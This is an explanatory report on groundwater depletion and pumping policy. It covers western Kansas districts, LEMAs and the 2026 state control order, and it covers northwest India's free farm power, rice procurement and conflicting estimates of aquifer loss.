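Inside a district, Kansas Legislature's *Initiation of proceedings for designation of intensive groundwater use control areas* (2018) requires the chief engineer to start proceedings when the district recommends it, or when 300 eligible voters or 5 percent of them, whichever is fewer, sign a petition. The chief engineer can start proceedings unprompted only outside the districts. So in the places with the worst depletion, the official with the power to cut pumping had to wait for a request from the people whose pumping would be cut.

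Kansas had eight control areas in place by July 2008, but none imposed a general cut in pumping across the southwest. The best known is in the Walnut Creek basin of central Kansas, where the state limited irrigation in 1992 to protect the water rights of Cheyenne Bottoms, a wildlife area. Wells there were harming a wildlife area with an old right and public support, whereas irrigators in the southwest were mainly harming one another.

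The Court of Appeals ruled that the chief engineer, then David Barfield, has no power to reduce a landowner's water right once the permit is issued, according to KOFO, a Kansas radio station. The case concerned ten irrigation wells in Meade County, which lies in District 3. The ruling did not abolish control areas, which rest on a separate statute, but it prevented the state from revising old permits one by one as the water ran down.

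### Better sprinklers, more pumping

For years the more popular policy was to help farmers irrigate efficiently. Most western Kansas fields have a centre pivot, a long arm on wheels that sweeps round a well and waters a circle. Older pivots spray from high up, so some of the water blows away or evaporates. Newer ones release it from nozzles just above the crop. State and federal programmes paid part of the cost of converting.

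In *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?* (2014), Pfeiffer and Lin found that pumping rose on average after farms in western Kansas converted to more efficient irrigation, in part because farmers changed which crops they grew.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 percent of the water from an old sprinkler reaches the roots, and 95 percent from a new one. For a crop that needs 15 inches at the roots, the farmer must pump 18.75 inches with the old system and about 15.8 with the new one. If nothing else changed, the farmer would pump about 3 inches less.

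But the new sprinkler also increases the return on pumping. Roger Holmes, a farmer quoted in KCUR's *Kansas farming is critical to the state's economy* (2026), estimates that an inch of water grows about 15 bushels of corn. If he means an inch that reaches the roots, an inch pumped through the old sprinkler grows 12 bushels and an inch pumped through the new one about 14. The cost of pumping an inch has hardly changed, so the farmer has a reason to replace sorghum or wheat with corn, which needs more water, or to irrigate land she used to leave dry. A well that was too weak to keep a field of corn alive through July may now provide enough water.

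A farmer who switches to more efficient irrigation can deplete the aquifer faster even if she pumps the same amount as before. Some of the water that the old system wasted soaked back into the ground. With the new system, the crop takes up that water and releases it as vapour, so less returns to the aquifer. Efficient equipment reliably saves water only where something else limits how much a farmer may use. Farmers under a fixed limit will still want the equipment, because it lets them grow more with their share.

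### Sheridan 6

In 2012 the legislature created the Local Enhanced Management Area, or LEMA, a tool that starts with the farmers. A district proposes limits for part or all of its territory, and after hearings the chief engineer can make them binding. Kansas Legislature's *Local enhanced management areas* (2020) restricts the chief engineer's review to a list of points, including whether the controls are adequate to meet the plan's own stated goals. A plan with low goals can therefore pass that test with weak controls.

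The first LEMA, Sheridan 6, covers 99 square miles of District 4, mostly in Sheridan County. It began in 2013 and aimed to cut pumping to 20 percent below past use. Most irrigators received 55 inches of water per acre for five years, an average of 11 inches a year. They could divide it among the years as they liked, perhaps using 14 inches in a drought and 8 in a wet summer. This flexibility matters because rainfall there varies so much that a farmer with a strict yearly limit could lose her crop in a dry year and have water to spare in the next.

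Krystal Drysdale and Nathan Hendricks studied the results in *Adaptation to an irrigation water restriction imposed through local governance* (2018). Pumping varies with the weather, so a drop after 2013 would prove little by itself. They therefore compared the change inside the boundary with the change among nearby irrigators outside it, who had similar weather and crop prices but no limit. The restriction reduced water use by 26 percent. Farmers mostly kept the same crops on the same land and gave them less water.

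Jillian Deines and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result by another method in *Quantifying irrigation adaptation strategies in response to stakeholder-driven groundwater management*. They combined pumping records with satellite maps of irrigated fields to estimate how much farmers would have pumped between 2013 and 2017 without the programme. Actual pumping was 31 percent lower. Again, most of the saving came from putting less water on each field, and a smaller part came from growing crops that need less water. The two studies cover different years and build their comparisons differently, so the gap between 26 and 31 percent is unsurprising. Both figures exceed the 20 percent cut the farmers had promised.

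The cuts did not cost farmers much. Bill Golden, an economist at Kansas State University, found from farmers' own figures that corn growers inside the boundary harvested about 1 percent less per acre than those outside but had slightly higher cash flow, because they spent less on pumping and other supplies. As in the earlier pumping model, the first cuts are cheap because they take the least valuable water. Cameron-Harp (2025) notes in *Alternative approaches to meet GMD3 Q-Stable targets* that retiring a water right altogether is expensive because it also takes away the water the farmer values most.

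But the farmers in Sheridan 6 asked for their limits, and people who volunteer probably have the most room to cut. Later LEMAs are a better test. On 13 April 2018 the chief engineer approved one for the whole of District 4. High Plains Journal's *Chief Engineer issues Order of Designation regarding Groundwater Management District No. 4* reports that the state had proposed changes in February and the district accepted them a week later. The Kansas Press Association column credits District 4 with slowing depletion by as much as 44 percent and calls its measures voluntary. They were voluntary only in the sense that a local board proposed them, since an irrigator who votes against a LEMA still has to obey it.

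District 1 (GMD1) has a LEMA in Wichita County. In its request to renew the plan, the district reports that average pumping from 2021 to 2024 was below the goal and close to the level that should hold the water table steady. But in March 2026 the state's chief engineer found the plan for the next five years insufficient and gave the district 90 days to revise it, according to the Kansas Department of Agriculture's *Wichita County LEMA*.

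### How big a cut would hold the water level

The Kansas Geological Survey has a simple way of estimating how much pumping would keep water levels steady, an amount it calls Q-stable. For each area, it plots each year's average change in water level against the total amount pumped that year. Levels fall further in years of heavy pumping, and the points lie close to a straight line. Q-stable is the amount of pumping at which that line crosses zero change.

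Suppose an area's water level drops 2 feet in a dry year, when it pumps 100 units, and half a foot in a wetter year, when it pumps 80. (Again, the numbers are invented.) Each unit not pumped reduces the drop by 0.075 feet, so preventing the remaining half-foot drop would take a further cut of about 6.7 units. The level would hold steady at about 73 units of pumping, 27 percent less than in the dry year.

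The Survey estimates that cuts of 18 to 32 percent may stabilise levels in two of the districts. These are much smaller than the four-fifths cut needed in the worked budget at the start, where recharge was a fifth of pumping, even though rain adds very little to the Ogallala in western Kansas. The difference arises because the line on the Survey's chart reflects all the water entering an area, including irrigation water that seeps back down, some of it applied decades ago, and water that flows in sideways from places with less pumping.

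Those inflows may not last. When farmers pump less, less water seeps back, and the flow from the side weakens as water levels even out. A cut of this size could therefore keep levels steady for a decade or two, after which farmers might have to cut again. The cut would still be worthwhile, and Sheridan 6 roughly achieved it in its first five years.

### A deadline for the districts

District 3 had made less progress than its neighbours to the north. It is the largest district, with 14 counties around Garden City, Dodge City and Liberal, and the aquifer there supports cattle, dairy and biofuel industries worth billions of dollars a year. Its leaders put some of their energy into a proposed aqueduct from the Missouri River. In 2022, to show that river water could be moved across the state, they had 6,000 gallons driven 400 miles and poured out in Wichita County. They moved as much water as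 an irrigation well pumping 1,000 gallons a minute produces in six minutes, at a cost of more than a dollar a gallon.

In 2023 the legislature passed House Bill 2279, which required each groundwater management district to identify its "priority areas of concern" by 1 July 2024. Under Kansas Legislature's *82a-1044* (2023), these include any area where the usable groundwater will last 50 years or less. Each district then had until 1 July 2026 to submit a plan that would "reasonably address" the problems in those areas. If a district failed to produce an acceptable plan, the chief engineer had to impose one. District 4 has until January 2028 to identify its priority areas, according to the Kansas Department of Agriculture's *Groundwater Management Districts*.

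District 3 planned to name its entire territory a priority area. Critics suspected the district was stalling, since making everything a priority does not help anyone decide where to start. The district's leaders said the plan kept their options open. At a farmers' meeting in Sublette, a speaker named Rooney said that if the farmers did not agree on something, officials from Topeka or Manhattan, where the state government and its agriculture department are based, would decide for them (KCUR, 2024).

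By February 2026 the district had a proposal for a 25-year LEMA across its whole territory, which would have been the first of its kind in the southwest. Trevor Ahring, the district's engineer, told more than 200 farmers that stabilising the aquifer would take a 27.7 percent cut in pumping, spread over 20 years. To protect individual farms, the board wanted to cap the cut for any one well at 10 percent.

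Those two numbers conflict. If no well loses more than 10 percent, the district as a whole can't either. The plan could reach 27.7 percent only by cutting again later. Three successive cuts of 10 percent would reduce pumping by 27.1 percent in total, so even with every well cut by the maximum each time, the plan would need a small fourth cut.

### Who gives up the water

The farmers at that meeting were at least as concerned about how the district would divide the cuts. Holmes objected to basing them on past pumping, because a farmer who had been careful for years would start from a lower figure than a neighbour who had not. He said that with three inches less water, the careful farmer would harvest about 50 bushels an acre less than the farm across the road. KCUR puts the loss at up to $200 an acre. Ahring replied that reaching the district's goal at the least economic cost had to come before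 fairness.

Holmes's objection concerns incentives as well as fairness. Cameron-Harp warns that farmers who expect cuts based on past use may pump their full permitted amount every year to raise their baseline. A law meant to stop farmers from competing to pump water would then give them another reason to do so, at least until the baseline is set.

Cameron-Harp compares three ways of reaching the Survey's targets in District 3. The table applies them to three invented farms of equal size, which pump 20, 14 and 8 inches a year and must cut their total from 42 inches to 30. Farm A has the oldest right and Farm C the newest. The last row adds the district's 10 percent limit.

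| Rule | Farm A (20 inches) | Farm B (14 inches) | Farm C (8 inches) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same maximum depth for everyone | 11 | 11 | 8 | 30 |
| Same percentage cut from past use | 14.3 | 10 | 5.7 | 30 |
| Newest rights lose water first | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| No farm cut by more than 10 percent | 18 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 37.8 |

The first three rules save the same amount of water, but each gives different people a reason to object. A uniform maximum takes 9 inches from the heaviest user and nothing from the lightest. Percentage cuts take water even from Farm C, which already used little. The seniority rule follows Kansas law most closely, but it ends irrigation on Farm C. The rules can also be combined, for example in a percentage cut that pushes no farm below a set minimum.

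Trading would help under any of them. A farm whose allocation is too small for corn could sell it to one that is a few inches short, and both would gain. Cameron-Harp would limit trades to neighbouring areas that share the same water, and would test the seller's well first. Otherwise someone could sell permitted water that their well can't produce, and the buyer's pumping would add to the total.

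### The order of 20 November 2026

By October, plans to save the aquifer in western Kansas were under attack both for doing too much and for doing too little (Moore, 2026, *Groups are upset about plans to save water in western Kansas*). District 4's arrangements were also in dispute. *The Greater GMD 4 LEMA Dispute (Part 2)* (McEowen, 2026) presents District 3's plan as a case study for legislators who have to choose between local management and state intervention.

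On 20 November, chief engineer Earl Lewis rejected District 3's plan because he decided the district had done too little. The state had already returned the plan once, and Lewis said the revisions were minor. He designated the Southwest Kansas Intensive Groundwater Use Control Area, which covers District 3 and the areas connected to it underground. KSAL's *Groundwater Use Control Area Established in SW Kansas* (2026) carries the state's announcement. Every water right except those for domestic use receives a five-year allocation, whether the holder is a farmer, a feedlot or a town. The first period runs from 1 January 2028 to December 2032, according to *Action plan issued for southwest Kansas groundwater level declines* (Fortozo, 2026).

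The announcement gives no overall percentage for the cuts, and each holder learns their own figure by letter. Ahring told the Kansas Press Association's columnist that some farmers had received less than 15 percent of their base water right, and that cuts like this would ruin family farms. Those farmers' pumping may have to fall by less than 85 percent, because many Kansas rights are for much more water than the holder uses, and in some places for more than the well can still deliver. A farm that has a right to 300 acre-feet but pumps 90 would have to halve its pumping if it received 15 percent of its right, or 45 acre-feet. Even that cut would be far larger than anything the district had proposed.

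Ahring also says the state should have held public hearings first, and he expects the district's own plan to stabilise the aquifer better than the state's. The district's claims that the state's cuts are ruinous and too weak fit together a little awkwardly. Both could be true if the cuts fell very hard on some farms and barely touched others, but Ahring would need figures to show that. He thinks the order may also create a water market, because it seems to let holders borrow or sell unused allocations, though he was not sure the state intended this. On Cameron-Harp's reasoning, such a market would make the cuts easier to bear.

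Lewis calls the state's plan fair and "more aggressive" than the district's. The state had expected a plan to stabilise water levels within 25 years, but Lewis said that under the district's plan this would have taken 40 to 50 years and some areas would have been pumped dry. The district had also asked the state for $10 million as compensation or an incentive for its water users, which Lewis thought unusual in a conservation plan.

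If the yearly overdraft shrinks steadily to zero over 25 years, the aquifer loses as much water as it would in 12.5 years at today's rate. Over 40 to 50 years, it loses 20 to 25 years' worth. An area with 60 years of water left would not run out under the slower timetable, though the loss would be serious. An area with 15 years left would run out under the slower timetable but not the faster one. Lewis therefore has the stronger argument on timing, provided that the state's allocations stabilise levels on schedule, which nobody can check until some years after 2028.

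### Why nobody used the power sooner

This was the first time the state imposed mandatory reductions in western Kansas against a district's wishes. The Kansas Press Association column calls it the first time that anyone has ordered mandatory reductions there, which is fair for District 3, but the LEMAs in the northwest had already been binding for years. The decline was clear from well measurements by the 1970s, and the legal instrument that Lewis used dates from 1978.

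For 45 years before House Bill 2279, southwest Kansas had the legal authority to cut pumping. A state official could order cuts if the district asked for them, and voters could petition with 300 signatures, which is not many in 14 counties. Neither route led to cuts. The district's board answered to irrigators, and a request would have cost those voters money immediately, while the water saved would mostly have benefited them or their children decades later. Holmes, who told the meeting that he would be dead in ten years, said the plan mattered for his son.

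The legislature intended this arrangement. Under the 1972 law, local water users have the right to determine their own destiny in the use of groundwater, so long as they stay within the state's basic laws. That principle is defensible, and in Sheridan 6 it worked better than its supporters had promised. But the law set no deadline for districts to act and no consequence if they didn't. Nobody had a firm duty to start using the available powers, so the problem had no owner.

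House Bill 2279 imposed the duty, and the state issued its order within four years. The new law probably wasn't the only cause. Less water remained by then, and a decade of results from the northwest had made it harder to claim that cuts would destroy farming. But Lewis justified the order by citing the legislature's requirements, and the state had not used its older control-area power in the southwest until the legislature imposed them. California took a similar approach, relying on local agencies and letting the state step in if they fail.

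The order still faces opposition. Carpenter (2026), in *Retiring Kansas water engineer anticipates more legal conflict as resource scarcity grows*, reports that Lewis is retiring and expects more court fights. The first allocations do not take effect until January 2028, so Lewis's successor will have to enforce them.

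## Northwest India: free electricity, guaranteed crop prices and millions of wells

Unlike irrigators in western Kansas, farmers with electric pumps in the Indian state of Punjab pay nothing for the energy that lifts their water. Punjab and neighbouring Haryana lie on a plain northwest of Delhi, above thick layers of sand and silt that rivers carried down from the Himalayas. Farmers there pump far more groundwater than rain, rivers and canals replace. Public money pays for much of the pumping, and public agencies buy most of the rice grown with this water.

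### How rice came to a dry plain

In the 1960s India relied on imported grain, so the government launched the Green Revolution, a push to grow new high-yielding wheat and rice with fertiliser and irrigation. Punjab and Haryana became its centre. India's yearly grain harvest rose from 50 million tonnes in 1950–51 to 203 million in 1999–2000, according to *Strongly heterogeneous patterns of groundwater depletion in Northwestern India* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021). From about 1970, farmers in the northwest gave up maize, millet, pulses and oilseeds for rice, which they grow in flooded fields. By the monsoon season of 2022–23, rice covered 87 percent of Punjab's farmland, according to *Machine Learning for Sustainable Rice Production* (2025). Farmers grow wheat on the same fields in winter.

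About 85 percent of the region's rain falls between July and September, and canals deliver water on a rota. A tubewell, a narrow drilled well lined with pipe, provides water whenever the pump has power. Northwest India had about 100,000 tubewells in 1960 and 1.27 million in 2008.

The government also removed most of the risk of selling the crop. Each season it announces minimum prices, and its agencies buy nearly all the rice and wheat that Punjab's farmers bring to market. Much of this grain goes to India's subsidised food system. Other crops have official prices too, but farmers can't count on getting those prices.

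Free electricity and guaranteed rice prices give farmers little reason to switch to maize, even though a monsoon maize crop needs only three or four irrigations. Maize yields 20 to 22 quintals an acre (a quintal is 100 kilograms), compared with 22 to 25 for rice, and has no guaranteed buyer, according to a 2025 review by the South Asia Network on Dams, Rivers and People (SANDRP). A farmer who switches would give up income and security to save water that costs her nothing. By early July 2025, Punjab's farmers had planted about 66,000 hectares of maize and 2.2 million hectares of rice.

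### What the official accounts show

The Central Ground Water Board, a federal agency, draws up a yearly water budget with the states. It estimates recharge, sets aside a small part for natural outflow and calls the rest extractable. Where people pump more than the extractable amount, the Board classifies the area as over-exploited. The figures below come from the 2025 assessment, in an annex to a parliamentary answer published by PIB, the government's press office. Officials use billion cubic metres; one billion cubic metres equals one cubic kilometre.

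| Area | Recharge (km³ a year) | Extractable (km³ a year) | Pumped (km³ a year) | Pumped as share of extractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab | 18.60 | 16.80 | 26.27 | 156% |
| Rajasthan | 12.87 | 11.62 | 17.10 | 147% |
| Haryana | 10.27 | 9.30 | 12.72 | 137% |
| Telangana | 21.93 | 19.84 | 9.26 | 47% |
| All India | 448.52 | 407.75 | 247.22 | 61% |

Farmers in Punjab can't use the unpumped surplus of groundwater in Assam, in the far northeast, so a comfortable national figure doesn't mean that Punjab has enough. Hindustan Times' *India’s groundwater improves overall since 2017, but many states log fresh stress* (2026) describes a general improvement across the country.

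Bajwa (2026), in *Punjab groundwater crisis eases as over-exploited blocks fall from 115 to 110*, reports that the state's ratio has fallen to 152 percent in its newer assessment, for 2025–26. (A block is a subdivision of a district, and Punjab has 153 of them.) The ruling party credits its work on canals and says yearly pumping has fallen from 28.01 to 26.32 cubic kilometres since 2021–22.

Over the most recent year, though, pumping rose slightly, from 26.27 cubic kilometres in the 2025 assessment to 26.32 in the new one. The ratio improved because the estimate of recharge rose from 18.60 to 19.14 cubic kilometres. This increase may be real, since canals leak water into the aquifer, but the government has also lined more than 1,000 kilometres of canals with concrete, which reduces leakage.

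Most of the farm wells behind these figures have no meters, so officials estimate pumping from the number of wells and how long they run, or from the crops in the fields. An error of a few percent in that estimate could be larger than the year's improvement.

### Why the estimates of loss disagree

Satellite data let outsiders check the official accounts. Official data had suggested overuse, but NASA said in 2009 that nobody knew the regional rate of depletion. *Satellite-based estimates of groundwater depletion in India* (Rodell, Velicogna and Famiglietti, 2009) used GRACE data to estimate that Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan had lost twice the capacity of India's largest reservoir in six years.

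Later researchers covered longer periods and other areas. Joshi and colleagues assembled records from 4,417 observation wells in Punjab and Haryana. *Summer Monsoon Drying Accelerates India's Groundwater Depletion Under Climate Change* combined satellite data with a hydrological model for all of north India. According to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, a team led by Gautam Kunwar used the Board's data, satellites and storage models to study the places losing water fastest.

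| Study | Area | Years | Total loss (km³) | Loss per year (km³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodell and colleagues | Punjab, Haryana, Rajasthan | 2002–2008 | 109 | 17.7 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Punjab, Haryana | 2002–2010 | 24–32 | 3–4 |
| Kunwar's study, in Down To Earth | Northern and northwestern hotspots | 2003–2020 | 65 | just under 4 |
| *Summer Monsoon Drying* | North India | 2002–2021 | 450 | about 23 |

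Newer satellite work also shows groundwater declining. Deccan Herald's *Massive ground water loss across North India for past two decades* (2025) reports a loss of about 20 cubic kilometres a year across a similar part of the country. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization reported persistent decline in India and over-extraction in the north, according to Down To Earth's *India’s groundwater in persistent decline, warns UN report*.

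According to the official table, the three northwestern states together pump about 14 cubic kilometres a year more than their recharge. This is within the 2009 satellite estimate's error range of 13 to 22. But for Punjab and Haryana alone, the official overdraft is about 10 cubic kilometres a year, roughly three times what well records show.

A rough calculation suggests that the official figure for Punjab's groundwater loss, 7.7 cubic kilometres a year, seems high for the fall in its water table. The state covers about 50,000 square kilometres, and *Machine Learning for Sustainable Rice Production* gives the fall as 41.6 centimetres a year, which drains about 21 cubic kilometres of ground. If an eighth of that volume is drainable water, Punjab loses about 2.6 cubic kilometres a year. For the loss to reach 7.7, more than a third of the volume would have to be drainable, which is too much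 for sand and silt. The state government's own figure for the decline, 0.7 metres a year, would require about a fifth, which is possible but high.

So the official accounts probably overstate pumping or miss some of the water coming in, for instance from rivers that leak faster as the water table drops. The satellite figure may be too high as well, because gravity changes blur across state lines. None of this puts the decline in doubt. (The same paper repeats a forecast that Punjab's groundwater will be below 300 metres by 2039. At 41.6 centimetres a year it would drop another 7 metres or so.)

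Using well records, Joshi and colleagues found that groundwater storage across the region rose slightly between 1974 and 2001, and that nearly all the loss came after that. Leaking canals had raised the water table in some places, which would have hidden losses elsewhere in the regional total. Southwest Punjab still has waterlogged fields, while in Ambala, in northern Haryana, the water table fell from 10.5 metres below ground in 2014 to more than 29 metres in 2024.

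Changes in climate also increase pumping. *Summer Monsoon Drying* found that summer rain in north India fell by about 8 percent between 1951 and 2021, while winters became warmer. As a result, aquifers recharge less and crops need more water.

### An hour of pumping that costs nothing

Indian states began charging farmers a flat rate for electricity in the 1970s. *Free Power, Irrigation and Groundwater Depletion* (Gupta, 2021) attributes this to the rapid growth of the grid and the number of tubewells, which would have made it expensive to put a meter on every well. Utilities charged by the size of the pump instead. In Punjab the rate was 50 rupees a month for each horsepower (about 67 US cents at 2020 exchange rates), so a farmer with a 5-horsepower pump paid 3,000 rupees a year however long she ran it.

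Under a flat rate, an extra hour of electricity costs nothing, so a farmer keeps pumping until more water would not help the crop or the power goes off. In most states, utilities supply farms for a limited number of hours a day, around eight in Punjab's rice season, and this ration is often the only limit on how much a farmer pumps.

A flat rate also hides the cost of a falling water table from farmers. Lifting 1,000 cubic metres of water by one metre takes about 2.7 kilowatt-hours, or 5.4 with a pump that wastes half its energy. After a 10-metre fall, the less efficient pump uses an extra 54 kilowatt-hours for each 1,000 cubic metres. A Kansas irrigator would see the increase on her bill, but in Punjab the utility and the state budget absorb it. Gisser and Sánchez's result relied on rising costs to restrain pumping, and Punjab's farmers don't face those rising costs.

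Farmers still pay for new equipment. A centrifugal pump sits near the surface and sucks water up, which in practice works only to a depth of about 8 metres. Below that, a farmer needs a submersible pump, which goes down the well and pushes the water up. It costs more and runs only on electricity.

### What free power added

In February 1997 a newly elected government in Punjab abolished the flat rate. An extra hour of pumping had already been free under that rate, so the change gave farmers no reason to run their existing pumps for longer. Gupta expected it to affect which pumps they bought, because electric pumps became cheaper to own than diesel ones and a larger pump no longer meant a larger bill.

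Gupta tested this by comparing Punjab with Haryana, which kept its flat rate. If the two states would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra change in Punjab is the effect of free power. Between the irrigation censuses of 1993–94 and 2000–01, the average Punjab village gained 42 more electric wells than the average Haryana village, and the combined power of its pumps grew by 217 horsepower more.

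About four fifths of the raw difference in that comparison comes from a decline in Haryana, where pump power per village fell from 684 to 491 horsepower. In Punjab it rose only from 431 to 478. Gupta suggests that wells in Haryana may have been failing because the water was already deep. If so, the comparison overstates the effect of free power.

The depth figures raise a similar problem. Village officials reported that the water table fell from 8.6 to 12.5 metres below ground in Punjab and from 20.2 to 26.1 metres in Haryana. Gupta's main result, that depth increased by 16 percentage points more in Punjab, is correct, but Haryana's water table fell further in metres. Punjab's percentage increase is larger because its water table started shallower.

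The government's observation wells give better evidence because their data show similar starting depths in the two states, 7.7 metres in Punjab and 8.7 in Haryana. By 2002–2006, water levels had fallen 0.86 metres more in Punjab than in Haryana. The extra decline was largest where the water was 6 to 10 metres down, near the maximum depth at which a centrifugal pump works. Gupta argues that farmers there saw their neighbours buying stronger pumps and did the same to keep their access to water, which is the race to pump described in the economic models.

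Punjab had a flat charge again from 2002 to 2005, during most of the years in Gupta's second set of readings, so the extra decline probably reflects pumps that farmers had bought while power was free and then kept using. The evidence supports a real but moderate effect from free power, which made an existing problem worse. Most of the damage to incentives dates from the earlier flat rate. The size of a flat charge still seems to matter elsewhere. Gupta cites work by Badiani-Magnusson and Jessoe on 344 districts, where extraction fell by about a million cubic metres for each rupee added to the monthly charge per horsepower.

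### Rationing power, or paying farmers to leave it unused

Charging farmers by the hour for electricity would give them a reason to use less, but few Indian politicians have been willing to try it. Instead, they ration the hours of supply each day. In *Rationing the Commons* (2022), Nicholas Ryan and Anant Sudarshan studied this rationing in Rajasthan, where farmers paid very little for electricity but received it for only about six hours a day.

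Ryan and Sudarshan found that the ration held average water use close to the socially best amount, counting the cost of power and the cost to other farmers. But it was wasteful, because every farmer got the same hours of power regardless of how much they could earn from more water. A proper price would shift water to the most productive users and raise farm earnings by about 12 percent of household income. It would also leave many farmers worse off, even if the government handed back the revenue, which partly explains why rationing survives.

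As in the earlier models, pumping the socially best amount would not necessarily keep the water table steady. Rajasthan pumps about 50% more groundwater than its extractable supply.

Another approach keeps electricity free but pays farmers for what they do not use. Punjab's utility began piloting this in 2018 as *Paani Bachao, Paisa Kamao* ("save water, earn money"). It gave each farmer who joined a monthly allotment of electricity and paid 4 rupees for every unit left over. A 5-horsepower pump uses about 3.7 units an hour, so an hour of pumping cost the farmer about 15 rupees in lost payments. *Can cash incentives modify groundwater pumping behaviors?* (2023), by Archisman Mitra and colleagues, reports that farmers offered such payments in a Punjab trial pumped for fewer hours without harvesting less rice.

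In an earlier pilot in Gujarat, in western India, farmers volunteered for meters and received money for each unit of electricity they saved below a threshold. Fishman and colleagues, whose 2016 study Gupta summarises, found no drop in the farmers' use of electricity or water. If the threshold is too low, a farmer who cannot get under it has no reason to try, while if it is too high, the state pays farmers for savings they would have made anyway. The payments also don't stop neighbours from pumping the water a farmer saves.

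### The wells that missed a boom in pumping

Telangana, a southern state, stopped rationing farm electricity in 2018 and gave farmers free power round the clock. Kumar, Gupta and Somanathan (2026), in *Removing rationing*, compared its districts with those just across the border in neighbouring states. Farm electricity use rose by 53 percent in two years, and the area under rice grew sharply.

Kumar and colleagues found none of this in data from the government's monitoring wells, which showed no statistically significant change in groundwater levels and no increase in the number of dry wells. Anyone who judged the policy by the official data would have concluded that it had not harmed the aquifer.

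Geology may explain why official monitoring wells in Telangana miss depletion in farmers' wells nearby. About 85 percent of the state sits on hard rock, which holds water in cracks and weathered pockets that may not connect. A monitoring well in one pocket can stay full while farmers empty the pocket next to it. In Punjab, sand and silt let water spread between wells, at least over short distances.

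That explanation is plausible, though other things could have narrowed the gap. Using 53 percent more electricity does not mean pumping 53 percent more water, since a pump in a nearly empty well uses power but delivers little. Telangana was also building canals and restoring village ponds in those years, which would have added recharge. *Research Roundup*, from India's National Geophysical Research Institute (NGRI), summarises a GRACE satellite study that attributes most of the state's water loss between 2002 and 2020 to groundwater use. But satellites can't easily settle the matter, because Telangana, at about 112,000 square kilometres, is too small for GRACE to measure reliably.

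The newer official readings are ambiguous too. In 2025, after heavy rain, the state's average water table was slightly above its ten-year average, but the area where water is more than 20 metres down had grown by 36 percent, according to SANDRP. The 47 percent in the official table is somewhat suspect for the same reason.

### Who controls the water, the power and the price

India's Easements Act of 1882, which dates from British rule, recognises a landowner's right to collect all the water under her land that does not flow in a defined channel. People without land have no such right. In practice, the law resembles the Texan rule of capture.

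Legislatures can restrict this right, and the constitution gives the main power over water to the states. State governments also decide how much of the farm electricity bill to pay. The central government influences what farmers plant by setting minimum crop prices and organising the purchase of grain, but it does not influence the cost of pumping.

India's government set up a national regulator, the Central Ground Water Authority, in 1997 after a Supreme Court case. It can issue penalties and seal wells. But it regulates only industrial and commercial use, in 19 states and territories, according to SANDRP's survey of government measures. That leaves out most of the pumping. *India Groundwater Extraction 60.63%* (2026) reports that irrigation takes 87 percent of the groundwater India pumps and industry takes 2 percent.

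The central government has also drafted a model groundwater law, which 21 states and territories have adopted, but adoption can leave farmers out. Rajasthan's 2025 law requires permission to drill any tubewell and makes industrial and commercial users install meters. Farm wells do not need meters, although agriculture uses 83 percent of the state's groundwater. Punjab created a water regulator in 2020, and its pumping rules also exempt farms.

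The states have the most important authority, but no deadline or duty forces them to apply it to farmers. Unlike Kansas officials, who left their power over pumping unused for decades, Punjab's government uses its power over electricity every day, in a way that keeps the pumps running.

Elections explain much of this. The alliance that won in 1997 made farm power free within weeks. The Congress party brought back a charge after taking office in 2002 but abolished it in 2005, well before the next election. No large party has campaigned on ending free power since. A scientist at the Central Ground Water Board told reporters in Rajasthan that "politicians don’t want to upset farmers".

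Politicians prefer to add water, because nobody has to give anything up. Rajasthan's Barmer district built 47,000 tanks, trenches and small dams between 2021 and 2024 for about 13 billion rupees. SANDRP notes that most monitoring stations there recorded falling water levels between 2014 and 2024, though this is a slightly unfair test because most of that decade had passed before the work began. Even after Rajasthan's 2024 monsoon brought 56 percent more rain than usual, 214 of the state's 302 assessment areas were still over-exploited.

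Punjab would take a risk by acting alone. If it charged farmers for power while the central government kept buying unlimited rice, they would bear the whole cost and most would probably still grow rice. If the central government bought less rice, Punjab's farmers would lose income and blame it. Each government can cite the other's subsidy as a reason to keep its own.

### The law that moved the rice season

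Punjab has restricted its farmers once, through the Punjab Preservation of Subsoil Water Act of 2009, which followed a temporary order the year before. The act forbids them to transplant rice seedlings into flooded fields before a set date, originally 10 June. Haryana passed a similar law. In May the air is hot and dry, and a flooded field loses a lot of water to evaporation. By the end of June the monsoon is close, and rain can replace some of the pumped water.

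The rule is easy to enforce because an inspector can see a flooded field from the road, without a meter or access to the farm. Officials can order a farmer who plants early to plough up the crop at her own expense.

Planting rice later also delays the harvest. Farmers now cut their rice in late October or early November and want to sow wheat by mid-November. Combine harvesters leave the field covered in straw, and burning is the quickest way to clear it. Farmers burned straw before 2009 too, but the law concentrated the burning into fewer days and pushed it later in the year, when cold, still air traps the smoke over the plain, including Delhi. In *Tradeoffs between groundwater conservation and air pollution from agricultural fires in northwest India*, Balwinder Singh and colleagues (2019) found that the peak of the burning season is now 39 percent more intense.

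The law changes when farmers plant rice, but not how much they can plant. Groundwater levels have kept falling since, though they might have fallen faster without it. The law could not have closed a gap as large as Punjab's.

The state has since loosened the rule. Planting had usually started on 15 June since 2014, but in 2025 the government allowed it from 1 June, while experts wanted a date after 20 June. SANDRP cites an estimate that Punjab's 1.4 million tubewells can pump almost 4.4 cubic kilometres in a week. That must be far too high for actual use, because six weeks at that rate would equal the state's official total for the whole year. Still, flooding fields for two more weeks before the monsoon requires more pumping. In return, farmers can harvest earlier and have more time to clear the straw.

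### Under the border with Pakistan

The aquifer continues westward under Pakistan's Punjab province, where farmers also depend on tubewells. In *Declining Groundwater Storage in the Indus Basin Revealed Using GRACE and GRACE-FO*, Dharpure, Howat and Kaushik (2025) studied the whole river basin from 2002 to 2023 and found groundwater falling significantly under 84 percent of it. The loss of all water, including ice, snow and soil moisture, sped up from 0.65 centimetres a year before 2015–16 to 2.16 afterwards. A university summary, the Byrd Center's *Study Highlights Decline in Water Storage in the Indus Basin*, wrongly presents those rates as groundwater depletion, although they include these other kinds of water. The acceleration is also somewhat uncertain, because the satellite record lacks 33 months and the researchers filled the gaps using machine learning.

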